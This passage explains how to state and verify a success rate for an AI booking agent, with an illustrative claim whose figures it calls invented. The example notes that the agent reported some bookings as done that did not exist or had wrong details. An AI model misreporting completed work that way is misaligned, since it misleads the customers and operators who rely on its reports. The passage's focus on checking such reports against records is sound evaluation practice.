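When the claimed success rate is high, "correct" needs an especially careful definition. If the check wrongly rejects one in 20 correct bookings, even a perfect agent will score 95%. Human judgement alone may not be precise enough, since the Browserbase annotators disagreed about success on roughly a fifth of runs. Checking the date, time and party size against a record leaves much less room for disagreement.

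With a suitable test, the company could replace its opening claim with this one (the figures are invented):

> In November 2026, version 3.1 of our agent attempted 600 restaurant bookings, once each. We drew these at random from our customers' October requests and excluded none. The agent reported 500 bookings as done. We looked up all 500 in the booking sites' records, and 475 (95%) existed and matched the requested restaurant, date, time and party size. The 95% interval is 93% to 97%, if the bookings are independent. Of the rest, 15 did not exist and 10 had a wrong detail. The agent reported that it could not complete the remaining 100 requests, and we confirmed that it had made no bookings for them.

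The company could have used the same test to advertise that 98% of the bookings it placed were correct, or that it correctly completed 79% of requests. Customers can learn from the longer claim how likely a reported booking is to be correct, and can use it to calculate the other two rates. The claim doesn't cover shopping, flights or version 3.2.
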